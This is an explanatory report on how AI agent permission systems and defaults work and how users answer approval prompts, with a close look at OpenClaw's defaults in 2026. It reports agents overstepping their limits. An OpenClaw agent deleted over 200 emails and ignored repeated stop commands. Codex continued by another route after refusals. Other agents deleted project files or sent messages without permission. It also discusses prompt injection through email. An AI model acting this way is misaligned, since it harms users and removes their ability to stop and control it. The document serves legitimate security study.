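Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command outright and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a language such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who have written a shell rule. If they cover all command-line users, nearly everyone with a shell rule has a very broad one. If they cover only users with a shell rule, about half of those users have a very broad one, or roughly a quarter of all command-line users.

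A developer who is tired of approving the same Python test script might write a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". Claude Code then checks only how the command begins, not what the code does. A Python program can delete a folder, read stored passwords, send files to a stranger's server or start any other program on the computer. An agent that would need permission to use the ordinary delete command can delete the same files with a line of Python, without a prompt. Anthropic therefore regards interpreter rules like this one as essentially equivalent to allowing every command, and Claude Code ignores them while automatic review is on.

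Users write many of these broad rules themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the prompt named, and Claude Code doesn't offer to save a rule if the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. These limits prevent some accidents, but a developer can still add a broad rule by hand to save time.

### When things went wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. YOLO mode is slang for bypass mode. Most of the reports came from GitHub pages where users describe faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

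Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information about what would happen. Some reports involved both. Faults in the model contributed to 168 reports, and faults in the surrounding software, including its permission system, contributed to 218.

In many of the 31 cases, reading the prompt carefully would have done little to help developers understand what they were approving. In one example, an agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step, but approving it authorised whatever code was in that file. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a dense script and offered to stop asking for permission to run "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any text file the user can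 edit.

Restrictive settings also caused trouble, because people turned them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that said whether users could recover their losses, 40% described harm that was at least partly permanent.

The collection doesn't show how much riskier bypass mode is. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but those figures cover different products and periods. People also rarely file a report about a session in which nothing went wrong.

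### The reasons developers give

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. But 70% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions, so the answers depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

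Developers often gave speed as a reason for not reading permission prompts closely. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. A different interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. One-third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees relaxed because the agent ran in a sandbox or had worked well before.

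About 77% of respondents said they check a request more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The table shows how they judge different kinds of request.

| Request or situation | Response | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
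| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These principles are sensible, but developers may not follow them in the middle of a job. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind of action.

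That last figure would probably have been lower if the survey had asked about fewer kinds of action. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can also be reasonable, so the team treats the answers as reports of a habit, not as mistakes. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

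Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one time can't show whether developers heard about the problems before or after they began approving actions this way, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning users would make them examine prompts. Similarly, in the browser studies, apparently skilled users often clicked through more warnings.

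Developers who inspected changes to their code line by line were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. These developers may be more careful in general, or seeing concrete changes may make checking easier. The second explanation would fit the complaint of Zhong and colleagues that prompts show commands but not their effects.

Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports. Salerno's team recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums. Wu and Wermke's team kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were incomplete, suspiciously fast or otherwise doubtful. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual scrutiny may be lower than either survey suggests.

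Even an honest approval may be weak evidence of what a user wants in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who clicks "allow" twenty times may be tired or running late, and that software shouldn't treat those clicks as a lasting preference. Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals.

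### Fatigue or a change in supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one user message), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

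Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A beginner approves each step and so has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work and 52% said they check the result at the end.

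There are several reasons to interpret the rise in interruptions cautiously. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption. A user on automatic approval can no longer stop an action by refusing a prompt, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

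People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent a dangerous action. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users supervised agents in a similar way, interrupting in 4.5% of turns but objecting to the agent's output in 45.7%.

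Experienced developers probably supervise differently, at least for the quality of the work. They can often wait for the result, run the tests and ask for changes. Checking afterward is much weaker protection against a dangerous action, since a command can delete a folder before anyone has finished reading it. In Wu and Wermke's survey, developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. A developer can easily both tire of the prompts and supervise differently, and may watch the code closely while hardly looking at the prompts.

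Code review offers related evidence on the effects of repetition. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone usually reviews before it is added. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI agents. The reviews were made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews.

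The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, since reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting their code as closely as before. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during those months. If the code got better, reviewers would also have found less to comment on and approved more of it. The study shows that people's answers change as they gain experience with agents, but it is weaker evidence that their judgement gets worse.

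### What should carry over to people who don't program

Some of Claude Code's users are not developers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found users in business, the arts, management and science, among other fields. But Anthropic doesn't report approval rates by occupation, so any claim about how non-developers answer permission prompts is an inference.

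The arithmetic of approval rates and the problem with broad allow rules both apply to anyone who sees mostly harmless requests. If Ruth, the piano teacher, allows her agent to send any email without asking, the rule covers lesson reminders and also a message that reveals one family's unpaid fees to another. Ordinary users probably also pay less attention to prompts over time, since the browser and phone studies found this decline in people who weren't programmers.

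Poor prompts could affect non-developers more or less than developers, depending on what the agent asks. Ruth can't judge a shell script, but she may judge better than any developer whether a message to a pupil's mother is tactful, provided the prompt shows her the message and the address. She might also review a plan in plain language quite well, though we can't infer how often she would object from the 39% rejection rate for coding plans.

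Supervision by interruption is less likely to carry over. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the shift towards looser supervision may be slower in other fields. Ruth can't test an email that has already gone out, and she can't interrupt an agent while she sleeps. People who struggle with a task may also give up. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

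The figures for bypass mode and handwritten rules are the least applicable to ordinary users, because they depend on a particular product's defaults and on users knowing that such settings exist. The limits developers say they set may not apply to ordinary users either. Nearly 59% of Salerno's respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but a person who installs OpenClaw to sort her inbox has to grant that access before the agent can start.

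## What OpenClaw permits by default, from its first release to version 2.0

Since April 2026 at the latest, OpenClaw has by default let the agent run any command on the user's computer without asking. Claude Code, by contrast, had permission prompts on by default until August 2026, though many users switched them off.

The table shows the defaults for an ordinary installation on the user's own computer at three points.

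| Setting | January and February 2026 | April and May 2026 | Version 2.0 (end of August) and later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell commands | Unlisted commands need approval (date uncertain) | All run without a prompt | All run without a prompt |
| Sandbox | Off | Off | Off |
| Connections to the gateway | From the same computer only | From the same computer only | From the same computer only |
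| Unknown senders | Need a pairing code or a place on a list | Need a pairing code | Need a pairing code in most chat apps |
| Passwords and keys | Files on disk | Files on disk | Files on disk, including a new unencrypted store |
| Add-ons with dangerous code | No automatic block | A scan blocks the worst | No built-in scan that blocks |

A user like Ruth, the piano teacher, probably doesn't know that most of these settings exist.

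### Command approval before and after April

Early on, tools ran directly on the user's computer unless the user turned on a sandbox, according to Clawdbot's *Sandboxing*, documentation from 9 January 2026, when the project still had its original name. The documentation calls the sandbox an imperfect boundary that would limit the damage "when the model does something dumb".

The early rules on approving commands are harder to date. OpenClaw's *Exec Tool*, written some time between the last renaming and mid-April, describes a fairly cautious default. The agent could run a command without the user's approval only if every program in it was either on the user's list of allowed programs or one of a few simple text filters that the developers considered safe.

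According to the same page, until a correction was made, if a user had told the agent to run commands in the sandbox but had never turned the sandbox on, the commands ran directly on the computer without warning. It isn't clear whether those commands needed approval. People who installed the agent in the first weeks of the surge may therefore have had less protection than the table suggests.

By 17 April the default had reversed. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists the new values as "full" for what the agent may run and "off" for prompts. A version from 7 May uses the slang name for bypass mode: "YOLO is the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". Two files control approvals, and a restriction in either brings the prompts back, but neither file contained one by default.

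The setting also affected other companies' software. When OpenClaw worked through Claude's command-line program, it started that program in bypass mode too, unless the user had configured it differently. A user could therefore be running Claude with its prompts off without having chosen that in Claude.

By the end of May, OpenClaw had five command modes, including a middle option called "auto", which runs listed commands and sends others for review. By late July, its documentation recommended "auto" for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default", but new installations still got "full".

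### What "Full Access" means in version 2.0

The sandbox in version 2.0 is off by default. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for that version, states that "Direct execution remains the default". Clawdbot already had a sandbox in January, and version 2.0 extended it, for example by giving some guests on a shared installation a sandbox of their own. Some coverage of version 2.0 wrongly described the sandbox as new, including ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register.

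The release also introduced four permission modes, which a user can choose separately for each conversation. The browser app now calls them:

- Read only: the agent can read files in its working folder but can't run commands.
- Ask me: it can also change files in that folder, and a person approves any command that isn't on the list.
- Auto-review: it has the same folder, and a second model allows a command, blocks it or passes it to a person.
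- Full access: it can use any file and run any command, and nobody reviews what it does.

A user who has set nothing gets full access. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, from October, states that without other settings or sandboxing "the default is full access", and the maintainers were using the label "Default (Full Access)" by 9 September. The label reflects the current settings, so a user who had turned on prompts would see a different one. Conversations from before the upgrade kept their old rules, so upgrading alone didn't make permissions stricter.

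The label "Full Access" is at least accurate, and more informative than "Default" alone, but Ruth could easily miss it. In October the permission menu showed only an icon until she opened it. By mid-November, according to OpenClaw, it showed the name of the mode on wide screens but still only the icon on narrow ones. If she talks to her agent through WhatsApp, she presumably doesn't see the menu at all.

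Full access also lets the agent change much of its own configuration. In spring, the agent's settings tool could change only a narrow set of options. Since version 2.0, the agent can pass proposed changes to a separate set-up tool, and full access authorises permitted changes without a prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. By November, these could include installing plugins, add-ons that run inside the gateway. The agent still can't approve an expansion of its own standing authority, and the user can require human approval for every change. But users now finish setting up the agent by talking to it, so a casual remark may lead to a lasting change that they never see as a setting.

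The defaults continued to loosen in the autumn. In October, one of the agent's file-editing tools could edit only files in the working folder, even when commands were unrestricted. By mid-November, it could edit files anywhere. This probably made little practical difference, because the agent could already change any file by running a command.

### Was the gateway open to the whole network?

OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, an unofficial guide from February 2026, warned that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default, so anyone on the internet could reach it if the firewall let them through. It reported 1,987 installations visible on the public internet. But OpenClaw's *Onboarding Wizard (CLI)* (2026), from 24 January, gives the default as loopback, which means the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

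The two accounts probably describe different kinds of installation. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, from October, the gateway uses loopback in a regular installation but is exposed to the network by default in container images. A container is a packaged program with its own isolated network, so nothing outside it could reach a gateway that listened only on its own loopback address. The images probably already worked this way in February. If so, someone who had installed OpenClaw with Docker, the most common container software, could fairly have said it was open by default. Ruth's regular installation would have accepted connections only from her laptop.

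Docker can also let outsiders past a firewall that seems to block them, because traffic to a container's published port passes through Docker's own forwarding rules. Cloud users can also expose a gateway through a reverse proxy, a program that passes outside traffic on to it. If the gateway isn't set up to recognize the proxy, strangers' connections can look local. By May, OpenClaw checked for this and refused such connections when no login was in force. The count of 1,987 doesn't distinguish between these routes, or separate them from cases in which the owner opened the gateway on purpose.

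OpenClaw's login requirements became stricter from January. For version 2026.1.8, the set-up guide recommended leaving the gateway's login off on a single machine. By 24 January, the set-up program created a login token automatically, even for local use, so that other programs on the computer couldn't connect without it. By May, the gateway refused connections if no login method was in place. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that version 2.0's installer stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login. While the maintainers were tightening these requirements, they were also letting the agent do more without asking.

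### Messages, passwords and add-ons

The rules on incoming messages have been strict throughout. An unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the user approves it. In the spring version, the code expired after an hour, and each chat app could hold only three pending requests. January's quick set-up was stricter still for WhatsApp and Telegram. It asked for the user's phone number and added it to a list of permitted senders. The exceptions are a few workplace chat apps, where the agent accepts messages from everyone in the workspace.

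Outgoing messages are much less restricted. By default, an agent with the message tool can send to other conversations and other chat apps, so a request that Ruth makes on Telegram can lead to a WhatsApp message to a parent. In spring, the underlying default also put all direct messages into one shared session, which suits a single user who switches between apps but could reveal one family's affairs to another. The command-line set-up changed this to a separate session for each sender, so two people could have different privacy settings because they had installed the program differently.

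OpenClaw keeps passwords and access keys in files in the user's home folder, along with transcripts that may contain private messages. The spring security guide told users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder might hold secrets, and recommended encrypting the whole disk. Version 2.0 added a Secret Store, which can insert a password into an approved web request without showing it to the model. The store isn't encrypted on disk and relies on file permissions, which protect it from other accounts on the computer but presumably do little against an agent with full access, because it runs with the same rights as the user.

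OpenClaw's protection against bad add-ons got stronger and then weaker. From version 2026.3.31, at the end of March, it refused by default to install skills and plugins if its scan found critical problems in them. By 9 September it no longer had this built-in blocking. It warned about plugins from unfamiliar sources but treated ClawHub as trusted, even though malicious skills had been found there in February.

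Some newer checks partly make up for this. Version 2.0 shows the user what an outside plugin would be allowed to do, and asks again if an update would allow more. To install a ClawHub release marked as suspicious, the user has to type its name. Typing differs from the usual click, and *The Fog of Warnings* found that such a change in the required action could reduce the spread of habituation. Neither check establishes that the code is safe.

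### Set-up as a newcomer meets it

In January, Ruth's first screen would have been a security warning. According to an unofficial guide on lzw.me, she would have had to confirm that the program was a hobby project in beta, that it could read files and take actions, and that malicious text could make it do something unsafe. The warning recommended restricting who could message the agent and giving it as few tools as possible.

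She then chose between a quick set-up and an advanced one. The quick version kept the default network and login settings and asked for her phone number. Both covered connecting a language model, choosing a working folder, linking chat apps, installing a background service and adding skills. If she already used Claude Code on a Mac, the guide told her to choose "Always Allow" when the computer asked about her stored login, so that the prompt wouldn't block the agent from starting.

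Neither version had a step for command approval or the sandbox, although the advanced one was supposed to show every step. The warning advised Ruth to limit the agent's tools, but the next screens gave her no obvious place to do it.

The maintainers later reworded the warning to explain that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted user and that shared use needs extra protection. On 21 April they added a yellow banner, headings and checklists, as described in ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw 2026.4.1-beta.1 Pre-Release* (2026). By then the agent no longer asked before running commands. Chrome's redesigned warning worked mainly because its layout steered people towards a safer choice. A better-looking notice with no safer setting to choose would probably change people's behaviour much less.

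Version 2.0's installer reuses model access already on the computer and checks that the model responds before saving the choice. The user still has to acknowledge the risks. In the version 2.0 announcement, OpenClaw's developers said they had postponed much of the configuration so that people could have a first conversation sooner. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* describes an even shorter path for people who already have access to a model.

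Ruth can change the settings later, but by then the agent works and she has lessons to teach. If she looks for help, she will find a command that audits her installation. In spring, the audit flagged unrestricted commands as a broad risk but described them as the chosen default. Its automatic repair closed open chat groups and tightened file permissions but did not change command approval.

The sample configurations from that time weren't much easier for a newcomer to use. One, described as a "safe default", protected the gateway and the chats but didn't restrict commands. Another, the "hardened baseline", denied the agent commands, files and automation. Copying the first would have left Ruth's lease exposed, and copying the second would have stopped the agent from tidying the folder.

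### How two alternatives start out

ZeroClaw, another open-source agent, is more restrictive by default. ZeroClaw's *The security model* describes three levels of autonomy, of which "Supervised" is the default. At that level, the agent carries out low-risk operations by itself, asks about medium-risk ones and blocks high-risk ones. These limits depend on how well the software judges the risk of an operation such as deleting a file, which can be harmless or disastrous. A user who wants something like OpenClaw's default has to select "Full", which removes the approvals and also lets the agent work outside its own folder. Some users may do so because they find the blocks irritating.

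E2B, a company that rents out isolated machines for agents, publishes instructions for running OpenClaw on one of them. The agent can't reach Ruth's laptop from there, so her lease is safe, but as with any second machine, the accounts she connects are no safer than before. E2B's sample code also opens the gateway to the network and turns off the check on which device is connecting, leaving a token as the main protection. If the user doesn't supply a token, the code uses "my-gateway-token", which anyone can read in the instructions.

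### The argument over the defaults

The maintainers' argument assumes that each installation serves one trusted person. In the spring security guide, they argue that approval prompts check what that person intends and don't protect hostile users from one another. They therefore consider an agent that runs its owner's commands without asking to be "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Their priorities are to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model's judgement last, which explains why they tightened logins while loosening restrictions on commands.

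The maintainers also want the agent to be useful. In the version 2.0 announcement, a user's brother asks which iPad she bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in her email and answers him. "The Claw just does it", the developers write. An agent that stopped to ask before each step would save her little time. Evidence from coding agents also gives some support for turning prompts off. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous request, so the prompts may add less safety than they appear to.

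Critics object that OpenClaw leaves protection to its users, which is the main complaint in ClawBeat's summary of The Register's article. The identity company Auth0 tells users to turn on the sandbox, which it describes as changing a couple of lines in a configuration file. That's easy for a programmer, but Ruth has never opened such a file, and nothing in the set-up indicates that she needs to.

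The maintainers' own advice also fits poorly with the default. In spring they told users to start with "the smallest access that still works" and widen it as they gained confidence, but a new installation started with nearly the widest access available. By October they were assuring users who kept the defaults that they were "in good shape".

A bigger gap in the one-user argument is that trusting Ruth doesn't make the email she receives trustworthy. The maintainers acknowledge this, but they usually close reports of successful prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other enforced limit. With the default settings, few such limits prevent a hostile email from triggering a command on her laptop. The argument works reasonably well for a skilled user with a separate machine, but much less well for the newcomers version 2.0 was designed to attract.

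That doesn't mean every user should get a sandbox or prompts. The built-in sandboxes require Docker or similar software, which is a lot to ask of someone installing their first agent, and in January the sandboxes had no network access by default. Automatic review is easier to defend as a default, if it works well enough. Each check takes some time and costs some money, but automatic review needs no extra software, and it became Claude Code's default for individual subscribers in the same month that OpenClaw 2.0 came out. OpenClaw already offers it in the same menu as full access, so difficulty of set-up is not much of a reason to leave it off.

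## What users set in their configurations in early 2026

The little direct evidence available suggests that few OpenClaw users tightened its loose default settings, though some protected themselves in other ways, such as running the agent on a separate machine.

### What 82 configuration files contain

The best evidence comes from public copies of openclaw.json, OpenClaw's main configuration file. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected every copy listed publicly on GitHub on 27 April 2026, a total of 104 files. Removing duplicates and files its software couldn't read left 82. Of these, 36 were backups, meaning configurations that someone had run and then saved to GitHub. Another 14 belonged to active deployments, and the rest were templates for other people to copy.

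| Kind of file | Files | Restricts commands | Sandbox on | Requires a gateway login |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All readable files, including other templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the backups that users had thought about security but put their limits in the wrong place. Users restricted who could reach the agent but left it free to do almost anything, and a login would not have protected Ruth's lease from an agent with that much freedom.

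The login figure may reflect the software's defaults more than its users' choices. OpenClaw's set-up program had been creating a login token automatically since late January. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz's study of exposed installations for the security company Bitsight, also quotes release notes showing that the first version named OpenClaw removed the option of having no login. Someone who accepted every suggestion during set-up would therefore have ended up with a login. The simplest explanation of the pattern is that most people left both kinds of setting unchanged.

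The zeros are also uncertain. Two files control command approval, and the team examined only one, so a user who had restricted commands in the other would count as unrestricted. Some backups may also date from before April. At that time, a file with no line about commands probably meant that unlisted commands needed approval. The team looked for only one sandbox setting name, so it would have missed anyone who had turned the sandbox on elsewhere.

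The sample is also small. Even if the 36 backups were a random sample, finding none with a restriction would be compatible with a true share of up to 9.7%. They aren't random, since most people don't publish their configurations. The files also don't show protections outside the program, so a configuration from a spare computer with throwaway accounts can look the same as one from a laptop that holds tax returns.

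The count is therefore good evidence that people who publish their configurations rarely use this file to add limits on the agent, but much weaker evidence that OpenClaw users in general were unprotected.

### Approvals that took up to half an hour a day

Some users did try command approval, and Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with it on GitHub from February to April 2026. One user spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then, in the paper's word, "downgraded". That could mean choosing looser settings or installing an older version of the program, but the user evidently wanted to avoid the prompts. If each approval took ten seconds, 20 minutes would amount to 120 prompts a day.

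Another report described a fault in which a user chose "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the name of the current account, and OpenClaw added the whole shell to the list of allowed programs. This permitted almost any command. Someone could have turned approvals on and answered sensibly, but still had little protection.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of friction leads people to abandon security settings. The evidence from coding agents makes that plausible, but the only evidence from OpenClaw is a handful of complaints, and people who had no trouble with approvals had no reason to file one.

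### Settings copied from strangers

Users can also copy their agent's rules from other people. Zhang and colleagues downloaded 393 SOUL.md files from the two largest community collections. Of these, 177 (45%) contained security language, typically a line such as "never log API keys" or an instruction to refuse certain topics.

The gateway enforced none of this language. Neither collection included an openclaw.json file, which could have held enforced settings. Some users tell the agent to be less cautious, for example with "default to action, not permission". The number of templates doesn't show how many people use each one.

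Copying someone else's configuration file can be risky. In *An accident with OpenClaw made me paranoid about AI permissions*, Han Wu describes pasting in settings advertised in a GitHub comment as "minimal file access". The agent then began deleting files it judged redundant, and Wu had to restore them from a backup. Wu asked whether other people read every line of their configurations or trusted templates from strangers, but nobody had replied. Wu was also building a tool to display permissions more clearly, and so had an interest in the problem.

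### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent did not follow a written instruction from a user who knew a lot about AI safety. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried OpenClaw for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). It worked well, so she connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

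LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reported that the main inbox was much larger and that the failure happened during compaction, which shortens a long conversation into a summary so that it fits within the amount of text the model can process at once. Dataconomy reported that this removed Yue's constraint. Her instruction existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing else restricted the agent once it was gone.

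The chat log Willison published shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told the agent to stop, but it kept going. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac Mini that hosted it.

Having a separate computer didn't help, because the emails were in an online account. An enforced limit probably would have helped. According to the log, the agent managed the mail through shell commands, so a rule requiring approval for commands should have stopped it before the first deletion, unless Yue had already allowed the mail program. Giving the agent read-only access to the mailbox would have been simpler still.

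Given her job, Yue probably knew the risks before the incident. Weeks of testing on a small inbox had given her some reason to trust the agent, but the fault appeared only with a large inbox.

### Installations visible from the internet

Internet scans cover far more installations than the configuration files do, but give much less detail about each one. A scanning company contacts addresses across the internet and looks for signs of OpenClaw's control page.

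Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported that installations rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* gave a higher figure soon afterwards, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gave a later count based on Censys data.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Installations | What it counted |
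| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with either of the two older names in the title |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | All distinct installations seen on the default port over the period |
| SecurityScorecard, first search | February | 24,034 | Control pages found by title |
| SecurityScorecard, later search | February | 40,214 | Pages with OpenClaw's icon |
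| CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 31 March | 63,070 | Live installations on four ports |

The totals differ partly because the number of installations was changing daily and the counting methods differed. Censys searched for "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which missed pages with the new name, then about a day old. Cruz added up every installation seen over 13 days, including any that ran for only an afternoon. The totals also depend on whether they count installations or internet addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses.

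Exposure may have fallen between February and March, since users had seen plenty of warnings by then, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. CyberDesserts put the fall at about 53% by comparing the March figure with a February peak of 135,000 from SecurityScorecard. The two figures come from different companies, and SecurityScorecard's own count rose by two-thirds within a day as it changed its method and new installations appeared.

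Censys found that most installations with exposed control pages still asked for a token, which fits the logins in the configuration files. However, Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted passwords and tokens as weak as the single letter "a".

Cruz also describes how people end up exposing the agent. They want to reach it from anywhere, so they rent a server and set the gateway to accept outside connections. The browser then shows an error because the connection isn't encrypted. OpenClaw's error message recommends safer routes but also names the setting that turns the check off. Changing that setting was one of the two most common workarounds Cruz observed. Chrome's redesigned warning, by contrast, hid the risky option behind an extra click.

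Cruz blames haste and says most users click through the set-up without understanding it. That may be right, but a scan can't measure what users understood. SecurityScorecard inferred poor updating habits from the 78% of control pages that still had an older name. But it scanned soon after the renaming, so many of those owners may have been only days behind.

The scans also don't show what the agents were allowed to do. CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes an agent from the count but leaves all its permissions in place. Ruth's agent, installed on her laptop with the normal settings, would not have appeared in any of these totals.

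### Separate machines, accounts and spending limits

Some users limited the agent by choosing where it ran. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyses users' posts, quotes someone who put OpenClaw on LightSail, Amazon's server rental service, "to avoid it having access to my files". Another user planned to use only models running on their own hardware for internal material. According to the study, users set the agent's access when they installed it, not during a task.

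It is unclear how many users ran their agent on a second computer as a precaution. Besides the run on Mac Minis, shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes small cheap computers, rose by as much as 42% over two days in February. Willison quotes The Telegraph, which attributed the rise to excitement about OpenClaw, and Reuters, which attributed it to a share purchase by the company's chief executive. Buying a second computer isn't proof of caution either, because an agent that works overnight also needs a machine that stays on.

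Running an agent on a rented server can also leave it exposed, because the user needs a way to reach it over the internet. Many of the exposed installations seem to have come about this way.

Reddit users often recommend isolating the agent. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. Of the 543 suggestions it extracted from the replies, about 27% concerned limiting the agent's access, 17% isolating it, and 10% human approval. One person recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes to code. Another asked the agent to confirm before making any changes, the same kind of safeguard that failed Yue.

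These figures measure what people recommend rather than what they do. People who answer security questions are probably also more careful than the average user. The advice is still consistent with the settings in the configuration files, because someone who follows it by using a separate machine may never turn on the built-in sandbox.

Giving the agent separate accounts can matter too. One Reddit user installed OpenClaw on a PC and connected it to Discord and Telegram, then found it sending messages on Instagram without permission. The user doesn't explain how this happened, but the agent could have used a browser already signed in to Instagram. Jin and colleagues report that OpenClaw's official guidance recommends giving the agent its own browser profile.

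In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) suggest a simpler option for people like Ruth: giving the agent its own standard account on the computer. They also offer a skill that changes the main security settings automatically. With the skill, she wouldn't have to edit files, but she would first have to trust another stranger's add-on.

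There is even less evidence on spending limits. The configuration count didn't cover them, and nobody seems to have measured how many users set one. In a post collected by Akhond and colleagues, a user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for, in six hours. Running the agent on a separate machine wouldn't have reduced that bill.

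### How users choose skills

Nobody seems to have measured how many users read a skill before installing it. The evidence from ClawHub is only indirect. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined the 65,175 skills listed there on 22 June 2026. About 78% had no stars and no comments. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85% showed signs of sensitive abilities, such as running commands or handling passwords.

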